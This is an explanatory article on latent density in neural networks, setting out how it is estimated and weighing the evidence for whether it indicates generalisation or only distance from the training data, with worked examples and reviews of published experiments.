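# Does latent density show how well a model generalises, or only how far an input lies from its training data?

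## What latent density is and what is in dispute

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another, called its activations. In an image classifier, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while the late layers keep mostly what helps to distinguish one class of object from another. The list of activations that an input produces at a chosen layer is its *latent representation*, which many papers call "features" or an "embedding". A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so a training set of a million pictures becomes a cloud of a million points, denser in some regions than in others. *Latent density* is the estimated probability density of that cloud at the point that represents a new input.

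Researchers first used latent density to spot inputs unlike the training data. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) claimed that it also shows how well a model generalises, meaning how well it performs on inputs outside its training set. Latent density is attractive in practice because it requires only one trained network and one pass through it, whereas the established estimates of uncertainty require several networks or several passes. Others hold that it measures only how far an input lies from the training data. Some doubt that it measures even this reliably, because a network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same latent region as familiar ones (feature collapse).

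In the textbook draft *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes that a model's uncertainty is inversely related to the density of training points. Valdenegro-Toro later warns that detecting unfamiliar inputs and performing well on them are different problems. These statements are compatible. The dispute is over how much can be inferred about performance from the density.

### Estimating the density

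Researchers cannot observe latent density directly, so they fit it to a finite *reference set*, the examples whose latent representations stand for the training data. Every way of fitting it requires assumptions. Most methods use the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

The plainest approach fits one Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, to each class. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, computed the mean μ_c and the covariance Σ_c (the spread in each direction) of every class c, weighted each Gaussian by the class's share π_c of the training set, and added them up:

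p(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

This takes a single pass through the training data and no further training. For their image classifiers, Postels and colleagues fitted several Gaussians per class, so that a class could have a less regular shape. They measured uncertainty as the negative log density, −log p(z), which information theorists call the surprise.

An older and still popular variant replaces the density with a distance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave all classes one shared covariance Σ and scored an input by its closest class:

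M(z) = max_c [ −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) ]

The expression after the minus sign is the square of the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from the centre of a cloud scaled by the cloud's spread in each direction. Two units therefore count for more in a direction where the cloud is narrow than in one where it is wide. The argument for the Gaussian assumption is that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply class probabilities of exactly the form produced by a softmax, the function most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. Other distributions imply the same form, so this argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

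*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that the Mahalanobis distance can replace the log-density only when the classes share a covariance. Otherwise, the log-density also depends on the volume of each class's cloud. Sharing a covariance also helps when each class has few examples. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than there are dimensions has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 1,200 training images per class, while one common network represents each image by 1,536 numbers. Pooling ImageNet's thousand classes removes the problem. *MahaVar* (2026) still starts from the same score and describes a refinement, Mahalanobis++, which first rescales every representation to length one so that the Gaussian fits better.

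Other estimators drop the Gaussian classes. A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump K of width h on each of the N reference points and sums the bumps:

p(z) = (1 / N hᵈ) · Σ_i K((z − z_i) / h)

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) compared uncertainty scores from this approach with scores from one Gaussian per class, using artificial data shaped like two interlocking half-moons. The results looked alike with 2,000 training points, but with 200 the Gaussian scores became rough and missed the strip between the classes where predictions are unreliable.

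*Nearest-neighbour* methods measure the distance from the new point to its k-th closest reference point, which is larger where reference points are sparse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) proposed using this distance, on representations of length one, to avoid the Gaussian assumption. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to turn the distance into a yes-or-no test by computing it for every reference point and setting the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of the reference points, say 5%, exceeds it.

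Finally, a *normalising flow* is a second neural network that reversibly warps the cloud of latent vectors into a standard Gaussian. The density at z is the Gaussian density at the warped point, multiplied by a factor that accounts for how much the warp stretches space around z. Postels and colleagues used flows for regression, where the output is a number and there are no classes to fit separately. A flow can fit complicated shapes, but it requires training another model.

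### Error and uncertainty

To ask whether density tracks generalisation, one needs a definition of error at a single input. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, start from the *expected loss* of a model f at x, the average penalty over all the outcomes that could occur there:

R(f, x) = E[ loss(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Let A(x) be the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach at x. The *excess risk* is the remainder, R(f, x) − A(x). For example, if the task is to predict a quantity with true mean μ(x) and noise variance σ²(x) under squared error, the expected loss is σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))². The first term is A(x), and the second is the excess risk.

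The split corresponds to two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data cannot reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model could remove, and Lahlou and colleagues propose measuring it by the excess risk. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the usual decomposition a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the class of models and the features available. For example, a smudged digit that is ambiguous at low resolution may be legible in a sharper scan.

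Three rival measures of uncertainty recur in the experiments:

- *Softmax entropy* measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes: −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class gets everything.
- A *deep ensemble* consists of several copies of a network, often five, with different random starting weights. Where the copies disagree, uncertainty is high.
- *Monte Carlo dropout* uses a single network but switches off a random part of its activations on each of many passes, and treats the spread of the answers in the same way.

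An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers mostly grade a score by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. Guessing gives 0.5. OOD detection compares familiar with unfamiliar inputs, while error detection compares right with wrong predictions, so a score with an AUROC of 0.95 on one task won't necessarily do well on the other.

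### Two classes in two dimensions

A small example shows that density does not always predict error. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the data has two equally common classes, each Gaussian with identity covariance. The left-hand class is centred at (−2, 0) and the right-hand class at (2, 0). The best possible classifier gives the right-hand class the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4z₁)), where z₁ is the horizontal coordinate. This probability does not depend on the vertical coordinate.

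| | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent density | 0.0796 | 0.0215 | 0.000027 |
| Surprise, −log p(z) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance to nearest centre | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected training points within one unit, out of 1,000 | 197 | 82 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the right-hand class | 99.97% | 50% | 99.97% |
| Softmax entropy | 0.003 | 0.693 | 0.003 |

Of these points, (2, 4) has the lowest density, about 800 times lower than the origin. Yet the classifier is wrong half the time at the origin and, if the pattern of labels continues upwards, only three times in ten thousand at (2, 4). The training data contain almost no evidence about whether the pattern continues. The classifier's confidence doesn't show this either, since it is as high at (2, 4) as in the middle of the class. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer their distance over the softmax, because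 the softmax assigns high confidence to a point far from the decision boundary however abnormal the point is.

A defender of density can fairly object to the origin as a counterexample, because the error there is aleatoric. The two classes overlap, so no predictor could do better than chance, and the excess risk is zero. In the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, softmax entropy is meant to identify ambiguous inputs and density unfamiliar ones, and users should rely on the softmax only where the density is high. The objection doesn't apply to (2, 4), where the density is tiny but the excess risk is also zero if the labels continue as before. The defender can still argue for caution because nobody has checked what happens at (2, 4), but that is a weaker claim than saying the model generalises badly there.

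The noise in the labels matters as well as the density. Kotelevskii and colleagues study a classifier that predicts by a weighted vote of the training points near x. For large training sets of size N, they derive an epistemic uncertainty proportional to

√( η(x)(1 − η(x)) / (N p(x)) )

where η(x) is the true probability of one of the two classes. In the example, the ratio of η(1 − η) to p is 11.6 at the origin and 12.6 at (2, 4). The two come out almost equal despite the 800-fold difference in density, because the labels at (2, 4) are nearly unanimous. One should not lean on this too hard: the formula is a large-sample approximation, and with a thousand training points there would usually be nobody near (2, 4) to vote.

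### Four readings of the claim

"Density indicates generalisation" can mean at least four things:

1. When a whole group of inputs becomes harder for the model, the density of the group falls.
2. Among single inputs, those with lower density are more often wrong, or have larger errors.
3. Density helps to predict errors even when one already knows the model's own confidence.
4. Of two models, the one that gives new inputs the higher density generalises better to them.

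Evidence for one of these need not support another. Experiments on groups typically damage the test images step by step, by rotating them or adding noise, and record whether density and accuracy fall together. They often do, but the example shows that this depends heavily on the kind of damage. The classifier correctly labels 97.7% of test points from the right-hand class. Moving all these points up by four units cuts their average density by 98% and leaves accuracy unchanged. Moving them two units to the left instead reduces accuracy to 50%, while average density drops by only 28%. A joint decline under rotation therefore doesn't show that density and accuracy would fall together under other kinds of damage. It also doesn't show that density can identify which images the model gets wrong, since density could fall equally for those it still gets right.

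In practice, latent density can predict a model's errors less well than the model's own confidence and still add useful information to it. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, tried to predict which ImageNet validation images a trained classifier would get wrong. The misclassified images were, on average, farther from their nearest training neighbours. Ranking images by their average distance to 200 neighbours predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.772, well above chance but below the 0.844 of softmax confidence. As an explanation, they suggest that the errors may occur close to the training data, where the network cannot tell the classes apart. A small network trained on the neighbours' representations, the neighbours' labels and the softmax confidence together reached 0.862.

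So a score that performs worse than confidence on its own may still add useful information to it. How much of the gain comes from density is less clear, because the small network also used whether the neighbours' labels agreed with the prediction, and a simple count of agreeing neighbours, without distances, already scored 0.818.

Raw densities are hard to compare between models because they depend on the scale of the latent space. Doubling every activation in the penultimate layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's predictions unchanged but divides the density by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. With 1,536 dimensions, the log-density drops by about 1,065, far more than any difference in generalisation could plausibly account for. Rescaling does not affect the Mahalanobis distance, but its typical size grows with the number of dimensions, so it cannot be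 compared directly between networks of different widths. A fair comparison needs a score without units, such as the fraction of held-out familiar inputs that have a lower density than the new input under the same model.

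## The view that latent density shows how well a model generalises

The claim that latent density tracks generalisation comes mainly from Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020). In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Using Density Estimation in Latent Space*, they presented a derivation and experiments, and concluded that latent densities "do not merely model distance to training data" but indicate how well a model can generalise to a given input. They later revised the paper, renamed it *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* and presented it as a poster at a 2021 workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

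If this view is right, anyone with a trained network and its training data could tell when to trust the network's answers without retraining it.

### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough

Earlier researchers had tested latent densities only by checking whether they separated familiar data from some other dataset, though some had called the result epistemic uncertainty. Postels and colleagues object that the right answer in such a test does not depend on the model. Whether a photograph of a house number comes from the same distribution as a collection of animal photographs depends only on the two collections. Epistemic uncertainty concerns a particular model's predictions, so it should be high only for out-of-distribution inputs on which the model does worse.

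Suppose two digit classifiers are trained on centred digits, but one applies the same small filters at every position in the image, while the other has a separate weight for every pixel. A test digit shifted towards the corner is equally far from the training data of both. The first classifier will probably still classify it correctly, but the second probably won't. A perfect OOD detector would give the same result for both, so using it to predict performance would give the wrong answer for one of them.

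*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* reports this kind of mismatch in practice. A classifier could handle data that an outlier test on its latent vectors had rejected. The paper calls such data "in-task" but not in-distribution. This supports the premise, but the paper is less encouraging for the conclusion, because the researchers then looked for a geometric relationship or a statistic in the latent space that would explain the behaviour, and their first attempts failed.

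Postels and colleagues use "epistemic" for all reducible uncertainty, including uncertainty due to unfamiliar inputs, which some researchers treat as a third kind. They also take uncertainty to mean, in part, that a model should perform worse on average where its uncertainty is higher, though an individual uncertain prediction may be correct. This requirement is fairly weak, because a score can meet it across large groups of inputs and still be of little use for any single input.

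### From surprise to the deeper layers

The derivation begins with the joint entropy of an input x and the network's output ŷ. Entropy is average surprise, and it splits into two parts:

H(ŷ, x) = H(x) + H(ŷ | x)

The second part is the uncertainty about the output once the input is known. For a classifier it is the average softmax entropy, and Postels and colleagues identify it with aleatoric uncertainty. The first part is the average of −log p(x), which is larger for less probable inputs. It falls short as a measure of epistemic uncertainty because that should depend on the model, and a density over raw inputs is the same whichever network one trains. The density also responds to every detail of an image, including those that don't matter for the task. It is hard to estimate too, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers.

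Their solution is to measure the surprise inside the network. Let z₀ be the activations of the first layer and z_{L−2} those of the last layer before the output. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's without any randomness. The output depends on the input only through these activations, so H(ŷ | z_i) = H(ŷ | x) at every layer. A deterministic step can also merge inputs that were different, but it cannot separate inputs that have become identical. Information can therefore only shrink on the way through the network, a result known as the data-processing inequality:

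H(x) ≥ H(z₀) ≥ H(z₁) ≥ … ≥ H(z_{L−2})

Postels and colleagues conclude that densities at deeper layers should be less "conservative", meaning less likely to flag an input as uncertain, because the average surprise is smaller there. They also conclude that these densities should depend on the model, because every earlier layer helps shape the activations. For a new input with latent representation z\*, they therefore measure epistemic uncertainty by −log p(z\*) and aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the output given z\*.

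A made-up example shows how this could work and how it could go wrong. Suppose a training set contains only 3s and 8s, and 2% of the digits are slanted. One network classifies every digit correctly, regardless of slant. The other misclassifies slanted 3s as 8s. Each network's last layer has two states, one for each answer. The table gives the surprise in bits (−log₂ of the probability).

| Input | Share of the data | Surprise in the raw input | Surprise in the correct network | Surprise in the confused network |
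|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright 3 | 49% | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Slanted 3 | 1% | 6.64 | 1.00 | 0.97 (misread) |
| Upright 8 | 49% | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Slanted 8 | 1% | 6.64 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average (entropy) | | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the correct network, the surprise at a slanted 3 drops from 6.64 bits to 1. The view predicts this drop because the image is rare but the network can deal with it. The confused network obeys the same inequality, and its surprise also depends on the model. Yet the only digits it misreads are no more surprising than the 8s, and slightly less surprising than the upright 3s it reads correctly. So a density can depend on the model without depending on whether the model is right. At this stage Postels and colleagues say only that they expect "some degree of model dependence", and they leave the rest to experiment.

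Another problem is that the inequality holds for discrete variables, whereas they measure the average of −log density. For continuous activations, this average is a *differential* entropy, which depends on the scale of the activations, as the density itself does. A deeper layer can therefore have a higher average surprise than a shallower one. Computers store activations with finite precision, so the inequality does apply to the stored values, but a fitted Gaussian density is not the probability of a stored value.

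The ranking of individual inputs can change too. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, study what happens to a density when someone describes the same data in different coordinates. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, then

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density, though no information is gained or lost. With the right f, almost any distribution becomes perfectly uniform, so no point is less dense than another. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to construct coordinates in which the densities follow any chosen ranking, by changing a single dimension. This holds even if one knows the true density exactly, so better estimation would not help.

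How much this weakens the case depends on the layer. In the middle of a network, later layers could undo a warp, so two networks could make identical predictions while ranking the same inputs in opposite orders of density. In the last hidden layer, a single linear step produces the class scores. That step can compensate only for linear changes of coordinates, which multiply every density by the same factor and so preserve the ranking. But a layer of 100 activations that feeds ten class scores has at least 90 independent directions that do not affect the scores. An input can have a low density because it is unusual in those directions, without any effect on the prediction. These directions play the same role as the vertical coordinate in the earlier example of two classes in a plane.

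None of this rules the method out. Training shapes the coordinates of a latent space, so they are not arbitrary like a mathematician's choice of f. Le Lan and Dinh also recommend building prior knowledge into anomaly detection explicitly. Postels and colleagues need to assume that ordinary training spreads the data out along directions that matter for getting the answer right, and whether it does so is an empirical question.

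### The rotation and noise experiments

Postels and colleagues trained a fully connected network, with 100 units in each hidden layer, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used standard training to find out how much information they could get from a density when the network had not been specially prepared for it.

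After training, they recorded the activations of the training images at several depths and fitted five Gaussians to each class, grouping the images by predicted rather than true label. ResNet18's layers produce too many activations for this, so they first reduced them to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They repeated the training and fitting five times.

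They then moved the test images away from the training data in small steps. They rotated the digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20, and added random noise to the pixels of the house numbers, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 80 in steps of 10. At each step they recorded the network's accuracy and how well the surprise separated the altered images from the originals, measured by AUROC. For comparison, they repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout and with deep ensembles of ten networks. For these methods, they measured epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the prediction and the network's weights, which is high when the individual networks are confident but disagree with each other.

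Densities from shallow layers flagged the damaged images after only small rotations or a little noise. Densities from deep layers responded more slowly as the damage increased, and their AUROC curves resembled those of dropout and ensembles.

This contrast between layers is the best evidence for the view. Density in the deep layers reacts less than in the shallow ones, roughly as an ensemble does, whose uncertainty comes directly from its predictions. If density measured only how much an image had changed, one might expect all layers to react as the shallow ones do. Ensembles and dropout are established measures of epistemic uncertainty. Postels and colleagues expect such measures to track generalisation, and they infer that density in the deep layers tracks it too.

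In a second experiment, on aleatoric uncertainty, Postels and colleagues sorted undamaged test images by the entropy of the output given the latent representation, and checked how accuracy changed as they admitted more uncertain images. With deep layers, the results were similar to those of softmax entropy, dropout and ensembles. With ResNet18's shallow layers, the results could be poor, which they attribute to the difficulty of fitting densities in so many dimensions. The experiment shows that the distribution of latent representations contains information about errors. But the entropy score depends on the relative densities of the classes at a given point, whereas the claim about generalisation concerns the total density.

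Another group later found the same pattern with a different density estimate. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (2025) measured density by the distance to the nearest training points in a latent space fitted to MNIST. Unaltered test digits fell in the same regions as the training digits, while stronger transformations moved images into sparser regions, where the classifier was also less confident. Filtering out the images least similar to the training data raised the accuracy of a separate ResNet18. However, the filter combined density with the classifier's confidence and with how well a decoder could reconstruct the image, so the improvement can't be attributed to density alone.

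### Unfamiliar datasets and a gap in a curve

Postels and colleagues also ran the conventional OOD test. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how well the surprise separated CIFAR10 test images from other images. STL10, another collection of photographs, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR10. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over five training runs.

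| Compared with CIFAR10 test images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| STL10 | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.806 |
| Added noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| Rotated by 90° | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| Flipped left to right | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Flipped upside down | 0.519 | 0.513 | 0.537 | 0.714 | 0.789 |

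The AUROC of 0.042 in the first row is far worse than guessing: at layer 1, a house number had a *higher* density than a CIFAR10 test image in about 96 of 100 random pairs. Researchers had already found that density models of raw CIFAR10 pixels also assign higher densities to SVHN. By layer 34, the CIFAR10 image usually has the higher density, and the density does as well as the ensemble. The gap between 0.736 and 0.723 is much smaller than the variation between trainings, which was about 0.05 for each.

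Some of the other rows may also support the view. Of all the layers, the deepest has the lowest detection score for STL10, whose photographs mostly show kinds of object that the network has learned to classify. It also detects rotated and upside-down images, which the shallow layers miss because they respond mainly to local edges and colours that a rotation preserves. But the table contains only detection scores. Without the network's accuracy on each kind of image, readers cannot tell whether 0.651 for STL10 is suitably low or too low, or whether the network could still classify the noisy images for which the deepest layer scored 0.681 and the ensemble 0.999.

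Another test does not require measuring accuracy, because a network trained on MNIST can only answer with digits and so cannot be right about a picture of a shoe. Its uncertainty should therefore be as high as possible on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The first layer of the fully connected network separated these pictures from digits with an AUROC of 0.975, but the tenth layer reached only 0.811, compared with 0.896 for the ensemble. The slower reaction of the deep layers is a fault here, and is an advantage only when the model copes with the unfamiliar input. The density would have to distinguish inputs the model can handle from those it cannot.

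The disagreement between layers also creates a practical problem. The same network and the same house numbers give 0.042 or 0.736, depending on which layer is measured. Postels and colleagues suggest combining information from several layers in future work. Until someone has a rule for this, researchers must check the candidate layers against the model's actual errors to find one whose density reflects generalisation. The method was appealing partly because it avoided that check.

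The ensemble that the earlier approach matched is also a weak baseline, scoring only 0.723. On the same pair of datasets, Mukhoti and colleagues obtained 0.972 from the disagreement within an ensemble of five larger networks, and 0.979 from the density of a single network whose features they had constrained during training. They describe the earlier approach's empirical success as limited, and suggest that its unconstrained features may be the reason. The choice of network and training probably also accounts for part of the difference, since the two ensembles' scores differ widely too.

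The last of the main experiments was a regression problem small enough to plot. Postels and colleagues generated 750 training points from the curve

f(x) = ½ (sin(4πx − π/2) + x), for x between −1 and 1

and left a gap in the middle of the data. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and fitted a normalising flow to its penultimate layer. The surprise was low where there were training data and high in the gap. An ensemble of ten networks behaved in the same way, and so did a Gaussian process, a regression method that assumes nearby inputs have similar outputs.

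The agreement with the Gaussian process is weak support for the view, because a Gaussian process with fixed settings calculates its uncertainty from the positions of the training inputs, not from the outputs. That uncertainty measures distance from the data, so a density that behaves like it in this test could also measure distance. The test cannot separate the two explanations because the target curve completes a full wave every half unit. The network cannot reliably predict the curve across the gap, so its error tends to grow with distance from the data. A more informative experiment would use a target that the network happens to continue correctly through the gap, such as a straight line, and check whether the surprise stays low there.

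This example also has a technical difficulty, because a single input number traces out a curve through the 50-dimensional latent space as it varies. A curve has no volume, so strictly speaking its points have no density in that space. The flow must learn a blurred version of the curve, and the surprise it assigns depends partly on the amount of blurring.

### What the curves can support

The main evidence is still the rotation and noise experiments, in which accuracy fell while the AUROC of the surprise rose. That AUROC measures how well the surprise separates undamaged images from damaged ones, not right predictions from wrong ones. Surprise scores with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how well they identify errors.

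Suppose a rotation reduces accuracy from 100% to 80%. In one scenario, the 20% of digits that the network now misclassifies all fall to densities below those of any unrotated digit, while the rest keep their usual densities. The AUROC between rotated and unrotated digits is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. In another scenario, the densities of all the rotated digits drop just enough to give the same AUROC, and the misclassified ones drop no further than the others. The plotted curves would be identical in both scenarios, even though density identifies every error among the rotated digits in the first and does no better than guessing in the second.

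Comparing the curves with those of an ensemble doesn't settle the matter, because Postels and colleagues measured the ensemble by the same kind of AUROC. Two scores can both rise as a group of images becomes harder and still rank the images within that group differently. The experiments therefore support the claim about whole groups of inputs, at least for rotations and noise, but not the claim about individual inputs.

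Density should fail when a 6 is rotated by 180 degrees. The rotated 6 looks like a 9, so it lies close to the training data, in the middle of the 9s, and the network will confidently call it a 9. The test counts this as an error, and 6s and 9s make up about a fifth of the MNIST test set. If this isn't a real mistake, since a person would give the same answer, then accuracy at large rotations is a poor measure of how well the network generalises, and the experiment judges density against that measure.

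In an appendix, Postels and colleagues directly tested whether density can identify wrong predictions. They took a network that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and fitted densities to its 256-dimensional features. On ordinary validation images, density separated wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.94 for softmax entropy and 0.92 for their own measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

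The researchers don't regard this as a failure. The validation images come from the same distribution as the training images, so many of the errors should come from ambiguity, for example at the edges of objects, and their framework assigns those errors to aleatoric uncertainty. That is a reasonable defence, and 0.70 is clearly better than guessing. But they didn't check whether density picks out errors on *unfamiliar* inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy house numbers, as the view requires. They already had the labels, predictions and densities for those images, so they could have calculated this.

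The same appendix reports mixed results for detecting objects that did not belong in the street scenes. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, density also flagged 24% of the normal ones, compared with 38% for dropout and 45% for softmax entropy. But density's average precision, which is higher when the top-ranked pixels are true anomalies, was 3.1%, against 9.8% for dropout. Anomalous objects had low densities, but so did many other parts of the pictures. Postels and colleagues write that they would need further tests to decide whether the features or the fitted densities caused this.

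### The reconstruction loss

An experiment in the revised paper makes the conclusion harder to maintain. Postels and colleagues wanted to prevent feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs look like familiar ones in the latent space. During training, they added a second network that reconstructed the input from its latent representation. The added loss forced the representation to keep more information about the input. After training, they removed the second network and fitted the density as before.

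When they repeated the tests on progressively damaged images, the classifiers trained with the extra loss had much the same accuracy curves as the ordinary ones but different AUROC curves, because their densities separated damaged from undamaged images differently. The amount of input information that a representation retains can thus change the density signal without changing measured generalisation.

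Postels and colleagues describe a trade-off in their result. The reconstruction loss improved the detection of OOD data, but it made calibration, the correspondence between the uncertainty and the model's performance, ambiguous close to the training distribution. This is difficult to reconcile with their conclusion that density indicates generalisation. By their own premise, OOD detection does not take the model into account, and calibration near the training data is the test that a measure of generalisation should pass.

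Density and performance may still be related despite this result. Accuracy is an average, so two networks with the same accuracy may get different images wrong, and within each network the density could still fall as the images become harder. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found that on rotated MNIST digits, a stronger reconstruction loss went with a better separation of right from wrong predictions. But the experiment does show that generalisation cannot be read directly off the AUROC curve, because a network whose density reacts sooner to damaged images does not necessarily classify them less accurately.

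## The view that distance from the data is what uncertainty should measure

Other researchers accept that latent density measures distance from the training data, and think uncertainty should measure this distance. In their view, a model should be uncertain wherever its training data provide little evidence, even if its answer there is right. Mukhoti and colleagues based their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), on this idea. It uses the Gaussian-per-class density from the first section, but also constrains the network during training so that distances in the latent space reflect differences between inputs.

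### Adding a point to the training set

Mukhoti and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as a quantity that is high when a point is new to the model and falls once the model has been trained on it. Latent density fits this description because a new point in a sparse region has low density, which rises once the point is itself a training example. They conclude that density can stand in for epistemic uncertainty if the latent space is well behaved.

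If uncertainty means distance from the training data, it is high at the point (2, 4) in the earlier two-class example simply because the point is new. Lahlou and colleagues instead use excess risk, which may be zero there. Two people could agree on every fact about this point and still disagree about whether its low density is a correct warning, because they define uncertainty differently.

The size of the effect also depends on how one estimates the density. Suppose we add (2, 4) to a right-hand class of 500 training points. Refitting the Gaussian raises the density there by only about 28%, because one point barely changes the Gaussian's overall shape. A kernel density estimate with bumps half a unit wide rises about sevenfold at the same point. The argument is therefore weaker for DDU, which uses Gaussians.

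More fundamentally, a probability density must integrate to one, so it can rise in one region only if it falls elsewhere. Collecting ten times as much data from the same distribution should reduce epistemic uncertainty almost everywhere, but for a given network it leaves the true latent density unchanged. The formula of Kotelevskii and colleagues avoids this problem because it contains N p(x), which grows with the amount of data near x.

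Mukhoti and colleagues nevertheless found that density rose with the size of the training set. Their Dirty-MNIST dataset contains equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous handwritten digits. They made each ambiguous digit by blending the latent representations of two digits in a generative network, decoding the blend into an image and giving it several plausible labels. They then trained constrained 18-layer residual networks on increasingly large portions of Dirty-MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the test images. "Disagreement" is the mutual information of an ensemble of five networks trained on the same data.

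| Training data | Softmax entropy | Log density | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.74 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.66 | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.83 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | −325 | 0.048 |

Softmax entropy shows no steady trend, as expected of a measure of ambiguity. Density rises while disagreement falls. The paper reports correlations between surprise and disagreement of 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10, but each comes from only three pairs of averages, so they are less impressive than they look.

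Judging by the very large negative numbers, the estimator seems responsible for much of the rise. One per cent of Dirty-MNIST is about 120 images per class, but the network represents each image by 512 numbers. A covariance matrix fitted to so few examples has almost no variance in most directions, so a test image that differs slightly in one of them gets an extremely low density. With 10% of the data there are about 1,200 images per class, and the problem largely disappears. The comparison also uses raw densities from separately trained networks, whose latent spaces can differ in scale. Networks also usually become more accurate with more data, so the same trend would appear if density tracked generalisation instead of distance.

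Another of their experiments is more informative, because it used density to choose the training data. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and repeatedly requested labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty. With low density as the measure of uncertainty, the network reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels. It needed 245 with softmax entropy, and an ensemble of three needed 155 with disagreement between its members. When the pool contained 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, the density method reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the softmax method never got past about 50%. Low density identified images that were useful for training, but the experiment doesn't test whether low density predicts errors, because an image can be useful for training even if the network already classifies it correctly.

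Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why a single network's softmax entropy can't serve the same purpose. The total entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the disagreement between its members plus their average individual entropy. Suppose two inputs have a total entropy of 0.6, but disagreement accounts for 0.5 at the first and 0.1 at the second. The members' average entropy is then 0.1 at the first and 0.5 at the second, so at least some members are more confident about the first input, even though the ensemble disagrees more there. Training only one network may produce one of those members.

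### Planning for the worst case

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) reach a similar position through decision theory in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. One of their examples is a chatbot for weather enquiries, whose users may type anything. It is trained only on weather questions, and even an unlimited supply of them would contain no information about how to label other requests.

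They therefore treat prediction as a game against nature. The model chooses its probabilities p, and nature then chooses the true distribution p\* outside the training domain so as to make the model's expected penalty S as large as possible. The model should minimise this worst case:

min_p max_p\* S(p, p\*)

The penalty can be the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what actually happened. With K classes, the best strategy is

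p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x inside the domain) + (1/K) · P(x outside the domain)

where p_in is the prediction learned from the training data. Inside the domain one should trust the model, and outside it one should give every class the same probability.

With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a Brier score of 0.9 whichever class is correct. A prediction that puts 99% on one class has a score near zero if that class is correct and about 1.98 if it isn't. In the worst case, the confident prediction is always wrong, so the uniform prediction is safer.

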